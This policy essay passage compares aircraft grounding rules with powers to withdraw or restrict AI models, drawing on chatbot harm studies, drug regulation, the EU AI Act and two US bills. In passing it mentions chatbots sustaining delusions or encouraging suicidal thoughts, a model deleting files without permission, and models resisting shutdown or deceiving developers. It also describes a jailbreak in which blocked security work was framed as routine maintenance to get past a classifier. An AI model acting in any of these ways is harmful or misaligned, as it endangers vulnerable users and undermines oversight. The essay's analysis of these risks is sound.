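Doctors' case reports show how a harm might come about. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on medication he had improved little, and his parents reported that he was increasingly secretive. He had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have sustained his delusions, but he already had them when he came for treatment, so the illness may also have drawn him to the chatbot.

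Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. It calls for long-term population studies, because case reports cannot show how often such cases occur. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which proposes that chatbots and delusions can reinforce each other, has the same limit because it also relies on cases.

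These harms also develop slowly. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and there is rarely a single tipping point. Others sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from people, though nothing in the conversation looks unsafe. An investigator looking for the moment when things went wrong, as one can with a flight recorder, might not find it.

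Hospital records cover far more people but contain less information about the cause. *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that suspected suicide attempts made up a smaller share of US emergency department visits in 2025 than in 2021, with the largest declines among adolescents and females. ChatGPT appeared and spread during those years, so the figures are evidence against chatbots having caused a large, general rise in attempts. They cannot rule out a small rise, because the effects of the pandemic were fading over the same period and any resulting fall could easily hide a few thousand extra attempts.

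Courts consider the question one death at a time. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denied causing the death and said in its reply that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026 the companion-chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by other families, which would end those cases without a ruling on what caused the harm.

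Statistics would hardly help such a family. In the example above, the chatbot caused 70 of 1,470 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 5%, far short of the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard. The family has to rely on what the chatbot wrote. A transcript can be strong evidence that a chatbot behaved badly towards one person, and it may reveal a fault that affects others. But lawsuits begin with the worst conversations, so they don't show how common those conversations are.

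### Harms that are sudden or easy to recognise

Some AI harm, however, would be sudden. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the staff would notice within minutes. Many of the dangers that Amodei wants a grounding power to cover, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would be sudden in this way.

A sudden harm may still be hard to trace to a model. Investigators at a crash site know at once what type of aircraft crashed, but malicious code usually does not show whether a model helped write it, or which one. Cyberattacks are also common, so one more is not surprising in the way the second MAX crash was. An authority might see the damage on the first day but need weeks to learn whether an order against a model would make any difference.

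Some widely spread harms are easy to notice. Users could see that the model was behaving oddly after the flattering GPT-4o update, so nobody had to compare death rates. They would also notice if a model began to insult them or delete their files. A harm is hard to trace to a model when it is also common for other reasons and the victim cannot tell what caused it. This is true of suicide and psychosis, and it might be true of slightly worse medical decisions or a slight bias against some job applicants.

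### How drug regulators find thin harms

Drug regulators have dealt with such cases for decades. Many side effects look exactly like illnesses patients would have had anyway, but regulators still find some of them and act on them.

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after the drug had been on sale for five years. In a trial of 2,586 people, 46 of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other problems caused by blood clots, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo. Heart attacks are so common among older people that a doctor who saw one in a patient on Vioxx would have had little reason to suspect the drug. The trial revealed the danger because it assigned people to Vioxx or the placebo at random.

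An even closer parallel from the same year is the Food and Drug Administration's review of antidepressants, which pooled 24 short trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, and none died by suicide. The agency required a prominent warning on the label but left the drugs on sale because they also help people with depression. Some researchers later argued that the warning itself did harm by leaving depression untreated, though others dispute this. A warning about a chatbot could do similar harm if the chatbot comforts more people than it hurts.

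For side effects too rare to appear in trials, regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. They then compare how often a reaction turns up:

reporting ratio = share of reports on this drug that mention the reaction ÷ share of reports on all other drugs that mention it

If 3% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure and 1% of the reports on other drugs do, the ratio is 3, and the regulator has a reason to investigate. The ratio doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, because publicity about a side effect leads people to report it more often.

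This method depends on doctors knowing what their patients take, and chatbot use, unlike a prescription, usually leaves no record. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often, for what, and how this affects their work and relationships. If many clinicians wrote down the answers, researchers could compare patients' records much as they do for drugs. Requiring developers to report serious incidents would help less, because a developer could not tell which cases made up a 5% rise in a common harm.

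The main weakness of the drug model is that it is slow. In the Vioxx trial, the extra risk became apparent only after patients had taken the drug for about 18 months. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for less than 15 months, and OpenAI changed it several times in that period. By the time a similar study found that a model was harmful, its provider might have replaced it. The finding would still matter if later versions shared the fault, but researchers would have to show that those versions did, whereas a drug keeps the same chemical formula throughout its time on the market.

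### What a provider can learn from logs and staged releases

The provider of a served model usually has a record of what the model wrote to each user, and it can compare versions by assigning them to users at random. Drug regulators would like to have both kinds of evidence.

Providers usually release a new version to some users before others. If they choose the first users at random, the early and late groups will be alike in age, loneliness and everything else, apart from small chance differences. Any larger difference in how the groups fare must come from the new version. Accident investigators cannot make this comparison, because nobody would assign passengers at random to a suspect aircraft, and airlines do not choose their routes and crews at random.

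Suppose a provider gives a new version to 50 million heavy users and keeps another 50 million on the old one for a year. If the new version raises the suicide rate by 5%, about 7,350 people in the first group and 7,000 in the second would die by suicide. That gap is 2.9 standard deviations, and differences between the two groups of users could not easily explain it. But no provider would take a year to complete a release, and none could ethically continue the comparison once it had reason to suspect that the new version was harmful.

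Signs of distress in conversations are far more common than deaths, so tracking them could reveal a harm much sooner, even one that national statistics might never show. Suppose 0.15% of users of the old version show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, and the new version raises that share by 5%. With 5 million users in each group, after one week the provider would count about 7,500 such people using the old version and 7,875 using the new one, a difference of three standard deviations.

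Signs of harm in conversations are only a proxy for the harm itself, and they could mislead. Users may confide more in a warmer model, which would make it look dangerous when it was only easier to talk to. A colder model might look safe because it drove people in crisis away. The provider would have to check the signs against evidence from outside the conversations, such as a questionnaire or hospital records.

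Providers already compare the answers that different versions of their models give. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% in real conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. It also had clinicians compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult examples, and they found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. Answers that clinicians prefer are probably better for users, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer people came to harm.

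Outsiders cannot repeat this work, because the company holds the conversations, writes the definitions and decides what to publish. After the MAX crashes, investigators from several countries could read the flight recorders and examine the wreckage. When a harm is spread thin, the provider may be the only one able to detect it, and the provider loses money if the finding leads to the model's withdrawal. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that reflected badly on it, since another company might choose not to collect them.

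### The privacy cost

Chatbot logs used as evidence can include people's most private conversations, such as accounts of their marriage, their illness or their wish to die. A flight recorder, by contrast, mostly captures the work of a professional crew.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT obtained each participant's informed consent before analysing individual data. That is practical with 981 volunteers, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users would more likely rely on its terms of service, which few people read. If it asked for informed consent, many would refuse, and those who agreed might not be typical.

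Having software scan conversations is less intrusive than having staff read them, but it still sorts people by their apparent mental state. If the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would mislabel 700,000 of ChatGPT's users every week. These errors would do little damage if the provider only counted the flags, but they could do a great deal if it used them to restrict accounts or call the police, or if an insurer or a court obtained them. People who knew about the scanning might also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

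To learn what happened to users afterwards, researchers would have to link accounts to hospital or death records, which means identifying the account holders. A health agency could do the matching and return only two totals, one for each version of the model. This would protect people reasonably well if the agency kept the lists secure and then destroyed them. Researchers could use the totals to tell whether one version is more dangerous than another, but to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death, someone would have to read the conversation.

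## Which parts of the grounding regime carry over to AI

Aviation authorities rely on several separate rules to ground aircraft, and lawmakers could adopt these for AI one at a time. Some need only a company that officials can identify and penalise. Others need a list of the model's copies, a repair that stays in place, or a test that shows when the danger has gone.

### A legal power with a stated trigger

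The FAA's power to act on an unsafe condition doesn't depend on who holds the products, so lawmakers could create a similar power for both served and open-weight models. They would have to state what kind of danger triggers it.

The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission such a power. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The amending law described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) came into force a few days earlier and did not delay that date.

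The trigger for withdrawing a model is loose. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU, but the article sets no such test for a withdrawal, which is the harsher step.

Article 3 of the Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal keeps an AI system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get the system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a served model does both by refusing requests. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal would mean taking down the download page, and a recall would mean reaching the copies already downloaded. The Act defines both terms for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what the developer of an open-weight model would have to do to comply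 with a recall.

The United States has no comparable statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the same month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August, but The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release it.

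The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Such commitments may make models safer, but they don't give any official the legal power to withdraw one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to regulate that power through mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

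Two bills introduced in July 2026 would create a power of this kind. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

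The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident. Incidents would include a model's interference with a lawful shutdown and unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but not events during structured testing. The Fable 5 jailbreak would therefore not have triggered the bill, because Amazon's researchers found it by testing the model. A law that applies only after an incident can deal with a malfunction that starts small, but it would come too late to prevent the first disaster that Amodei fears.

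Neither bill deals well with harms spread across many separate incidents. The FRONTIER Act excludes them by requiring a single incident. The AI Kill Switch Act does not exclude them, so an official who could prove that a chatbot had caused ten suicides might be able to act, but causation is hard to prove in such cases.

Both bills also have to deal with substitutes, meaning other sources of the same help. The FRONTIER Act excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives it too. But the bill counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's public model makes it available. Congress would need to choose between these readings, because the second would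 let the danger grow in small steps.

### Defining the type and binding the people who hold it

An order against an AI model has to define its scope by the fault, because the same weights can be dangerous in one product and harmless in another. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to define an order by whether particular safeguards are present, so an order could cover Fable 5 with a faulty classifier and stop applying once Anthropic installed a better one.

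By default, an order under the bill would also cover any model made by altering the original's weights, including by compressing them or merging them with another model's. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This last rule would be hard to apply, because AI-written text circulates online and a developer may not know how much of its training data came from a particular model.

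However, the bill would bind far fewer people than its definition of the model suggests. An order would apply to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them. That last group might include a hosting site that kept distributing the file on the developer's behalf, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights last year and runs them alone. An order would be more useful before the weights were public, because the Secretary could then restrict the model to particular channels of access, such as the developer's own service.

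The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the problem by covering only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or programming interface and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither bill would cover a small speech generator such as VibeVoice, although people can use it for fraud.

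A deadline is easy to set and enforce for a served model. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline and sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable, notify users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, usage data or a site visit, which is the nearest equivalent to inspecting a fleet.

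A company can withdraw an AI model within minutes of an order, but doing so is not always wise. An airline can land its aircraft before obeying a grounding, and a hospital that relies on a model may similarly need a few hours to switch to another system. The authority should set the deadline by weighing the danger of continued use against the danger of a sudden stop.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

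Aviation regulators can limit how an aircraft flies without grounding it. The provider of a served model has more choices, and O'Brien and colleagues made an early list of them in 2023. A provider could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable a feature, forbid a use or shut the model down. It could also combine these measures, for example by disabling retraining for everyone except outside auditors.

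They illustrate the choice with two invented cases. In one, a company raises the hourly limit on users' requests, and people start running AI agents that spread political propaganda and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use a rival's leaked model to find ways past a company's filters faster than the company can block them. The company considers keeping its approved customers online but cuts them off too, because the attackers might break into their accounts. The safety of a trusted-user list therefore depends on the users' own security, and this also applies to the organisations that got Mythos 5 back first.

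The AI Kill Switch Act would write much of this approach into law. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or move customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such a step could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The technology for many of these restrictions exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also assumes a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who retrains an open-weight model can remove the controls inside it. Controls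 outside the model, such as a hosting platform's checks on its customers, may still work.

Another approach is to authorise each use separately. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that covers one system in one setting and is modelled partly on an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. It would carry conditions and an expiry date, and the authority could revoke it after a serious incident. A hospital could then lose permission to use a model for diagnosis while a translator kept using the same model.

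This would create a register of operators, which open-weight models lack. A hospital that needed a certificate would have to identify itself even if it ran a downloaded model, and the authority could then send it an order. The scheme would not reach criminals or ordinary users at home.

Saparning's scoring rule needs revision. A system would receive five scores and pass only if the lowest met the required threshold. One score measures risk, which Saparning defines as the probability and severity of harm, so unless a higher score means lower risk, more dangerous systems would pass more easily.

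### Other ways to comply and permits to fly

Under Part 39, as published in the eCFR, anyone may propose an alternative to the method of compliance that a directive prescribes, or a different deadline, if the proposal provides an acceptable level of safety. The operator normally sends the proposal to its FAA inspector, who may add comments and forwards it to the manager responsible for the directive. The operator may use the alternative only if the manager approves it. Someone whose aircraft has been modified in a way that prevents the prescribed repair must also request approval for an alternative, and must propose specific actions unless the modification has already removed the danger.

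The rule works because a manager can judge the substitute, and because operators differ in ways regulators cannot foresee when they write a directive. Both conditions often hold for AI. Suppose an order restricts a model that sometimes deletes files without permission. A bank might show that its copy of the model works only on disposable duplicates of files, so a deletion would do no damage. The maintainer of an open-weight derivative might show that further training had removed the fault. An authority could publish each alternative it accepted, so that others could use it without repeating the tests.

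The US bills provide only part of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may ask the Secretary to lift all or part of an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill gives no such right to the bank or the maintainer, although they may know more than the developer about how their version behaves. Lawmakers could easily extend the right to both.

Part 39 also allows some flights by aircraft that do not yet comply. Many airlines have standing authority to fly an aircraft to a place where mechanics can repair it, and other operators can apply for a special flight permit. The FAA may add conditions, or refuse if the aircraft cannot make the trip safely.

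Engineers can repair a model without moving it, but they have to run it. The June order initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, which may have excluded people who could have helped to correct them. An AI order should therefore include a standing permit for repair and testing that covers the developer's engineers, government testers and the researchers who reported the fault. They could work on isolated computers that customers cannot access. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this, because it does not count giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. But the Secretary could also restrict development and internal use, so each order would have to state which tests remained legal.

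A second kind of permit could let essential customers keep limited access while they moved to another system. Neither permit would have much practical effect on an open-weight model, since people who already have the weights can run them anyway. A permit would still let researchers study a forbidden model legally.

### Reasons, appeals and the US Constitution

The FAA normally consults the public before adopting a directive. For urgent cases, the FAA's *AC 39-10* (2016) lists two faster routes: an emergency directive, and a rule that the agency adopts first and takes comments on afterwards. An AI authority could also have separate procedures for ordinary and urgent cases. But it would have to be more careful about what it published, because attackers can learn how to use a jailbreak from a detailed description, whereas nobody can use the news that a sensor is unreliable to crash someone else's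 aircraft.

The FRONTIER Act handles this by allowing redactions, which the Secretary would have to explain. Its orders would come in two stages. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgement and would last at most 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get notice and a chance to correct the problem. The developer could also apply for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the application, show the developer the evidence and justify the order. A final order would need a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh one.

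The protections are weakest at the start. The Secretary would send a provisional order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. Until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only a claim that the law was unconstitutional. An order that lasted 18 days, as the June one did, would have ended before a court could review the evidence for it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of an order, much as airlines could after the MAX grounding.

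The FRONTIER Act would also stop federal officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This ban might not have prevented the June order. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a future secretary could argue that the ban doesn't cover that reason.

The EU AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product enforcement. That law requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to hear from the company first.

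The First Amendment raises another problem in the US, because it protects speech and AI models mostly produce text. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. They think courts will probably not protect weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as an expression of ideas. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

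If the First Amendment does apply, an order against a model could be a prior restraint, a government action that stops speech before it happens. To stop a newspaper from publishing a secret, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Courts more readily accept licensing schemes that have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI could meet these conditions, but they warn that an outright ban is closer to the kind of order that faces the stricter test.

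The four conditions concern permission to release a model, but they are also a useful check on an order to withdraw one. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on standards, speed and the burden of proof, and poorly on early access to a court. The June order did poorly on standards and the burden of proof.

A narrow restriction may face a harder constitutional test than a complete shutdown. Ordering a provider to block instructions for biological weapons restricts speech by subject, and courts usually allow that only if the government has a compelling reason and the rule is narrowly tailored. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this test, because the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups. Shutting down the whole model would not single out any subject, so courts might judge it more leniently, although it would block far more harmless speech.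 Lawmakers who prefer narrow restrictions should therefore define the dangerous material precisely.

Mark and Scher also argue that Congress must pass a new law before agencies can take on such a large role. They think licensing raises only minor objections about fair procedure. Those objections would be stronger against a withdrawal, because it takes away something that a company and its customers already have.

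### Who checks the correction

The FAA kept the MAX grounded until it had approved the new design. Such an independent check depends on a test that can show the danger is gone, but AI tests usually cover only a sample of possible requests. The check can still work for a served model if the authority states in advance which failures it will look for and how many it will tolerate.

The EU has most of the legal basis for such checks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues proposed that a developer could keep a model offline until independent reviewers approved its return.

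Under the FRONTIER Act, each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe a correction if one is possible, which the June order did not do. But the Secretary does not have to get the correction independently tested, and the order lapses on schedule even if the developer has corrected nothing. To keep a model withdrawn after that, the government would have to show again that it was dangerous, whereas an aircraft stays grounded until somebody shows that it is safe.

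That reversal protects developers from an indefinite ban, which matters because a frontier model loses value quickly. But it would be risky if testers needed more than 45 days to understand a fault. Congress could keep the time limits but allow one extension when an independent evaluator certifies that essential tests are still under way.

An evaluator can test a corrected version of an open-weight model just as well, but the test doesn't affect copies of the old version.

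### Reports from makers and operators

Aircraft manufacturers have to report defects, and US airlines have to report certain failures. The reports required by AI law come mostly from developers and are mostly about incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

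These deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act or in Anthropic's own proposal. However, the state laws may not last. The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on reporting frontier AI incidents, including those in the California and New York laws, with a federal duty (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act might not require developers to report a jailbreak that researchers find before anyone misuses it. The act defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with the weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model's deception of its developer. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, but they would first decide whether a jailbreak was that serious. An aviation-style rule would require them to report any defect above a stated severity, even if it had done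 no harm. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could supply the threshold.

The larger gap is in reporting by operators. In June, the warning reached the government because Amazon chose to pass it on. If cloud companies and large business customers had to report serious faults to both the developer and the authority, such warnings would depend less on personal connections. These reports would matter even more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see how people use it. A company that runs the model could still report a fault, but a hobbyist probably would not.

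### Orders that cross borders

Aviation regulators send one another safety notices and often adopt one another's directives, as the FAA did for the Airbus A320. They can do this because they use similar definitions and trust one another's technical work. Each still makes its own decision, as when regulators grounded the MAX on different dates.

Withdrawing a served model takes less cooperation of this kind, because the provider's home country can cut off users worldwide. Other countries worry instead that they may lose a model without being consulted or seeing any evidence. A useful agreement would require the country issuing an order to notify the others promptly, share its finding and let their essential services apply for temporary access. An order against an open-weight model needs wide cooperation, because a hosting site in just one country could ignore the order and supply users everywhere.

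Zhang and colleagues find that China, the EU and US states increasingly name the same catastrophic dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Regulators could start by agreeing which severity levels in their systems match, so that each would know how severe an incident another was warning about. This modest step would not require rival governments to obey each other's orders.

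The table sets out what each part of the regime depends on and how well it works for the two kinds of model.

| Element | Depends on | Served model | Open-weight model | Existing law or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power with a trigger | A danger that somebody can establish | Carries over | Carries over, but achieves less | EU AI Act; FRONTIER Act |
| Scope by type | A fault that copies share | Carries over if the scope follows the fault | Needs rules for derivatives | FRONTIER Act |
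| Binding duty and deadline | A known party in control | Carries over | Reaches developers and perhaps hosts | EU AI Act; both US bills |
| Graded responses | Control over users and features | More choices than in aviation | Mostly fails | O'Brien and colleagues; AI Kill Switch Act |
| Alternative compliance | An official who can judge a substitute | Carries over | Works for those who apply | Part 39; partly the FRONTIER Act |
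| Special permits | A limited use that is safe | Becomes a permit to test, repair or switch | Little practical effect | Part 39; partly the FRONTIER Act |
| Reasons and appeal | Evidence the authority can disclose | Carries over, with redactions | Many holders never hear of the order | EU AI Act; both US bills |
| Independent check before return | A test of the correction | Needs agreed failure limits | Cannot remove the old version | EU AI Act; O'Brien and colleagues |
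| Reporting | People who notice faults and must report them | Developers report; operators mostly need not | Developer sees little | California and New York laws |
| Cooperation between regulators | Shared definitions and trust | One country may be enough | Most countries must take part | No binding regime for withdrawals |

### A directive for Fable 5

A US airworthiness directive has standard headings for the products it covers, the unsafe condition, the required actions and the time allowed. The table below adapts them to the Fable 5 jailbreak. The time limits are invented, and the other entries draw on public information about the June case. The last column shows what would happen to each entry if Anthropic had published the weights.

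| Heading | Entry for Fable 5 | If the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Fable 5 with its original safety classifier, on Anthropic's service and all cloud platforms. Excludes Mythos 5. | Breaks: users can run the weights without the classifier |
| Unsafe condition | Users can get blocked security work by presenting it as routine maintenance. In one known case the model also wrote code that exploits a flaw. | Changes: the danger is the model's own ability |
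| Required action | Block the technique, or send such requests to a less capable model. If neither works, suspend access. | Breaks: nobody can install a filter on every copy |
| Compliance time | 24 hours from receipt | Breaks for unknown holders, who receive nothing |
| Alternative compliance | Customers may keep access if they verify their users and monitor for the technique | Works for organisations that come forward |
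| Repair and testing permit | Anthropic's engineers of any nationality, government testers and Amazon's researchers | Holders can test without one |
| Reports | Anthropic searches its logs for earlier use of the technique and reports the results | Hosts can report downloads, but not use |
| Conditions for return | Government testers confirm that the new classifier blocks the technique at an agreed rate | Breaks: the old version stays in use |
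| Review and expiry | Hearing within 10 days, access to a court, expiry after 45 days | The developer and hosts can appeal; expiry changes little |

The entry for the unsafe condition is accurate, but it would not justify a shutdown because it describes what the model did without showing that this put anyone in more danger. An official filling in this form would have had to either supply evidence of that danger or order Anthropic to install the filter while the model stayed online.

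If the weights were public, the classifier would no longer matter, so the official would have to define the unsafe condition as the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The official could still order hosts to stop distributing the file, but could not write a condition for return that anyone could meet, because existing copies would keep that ability.
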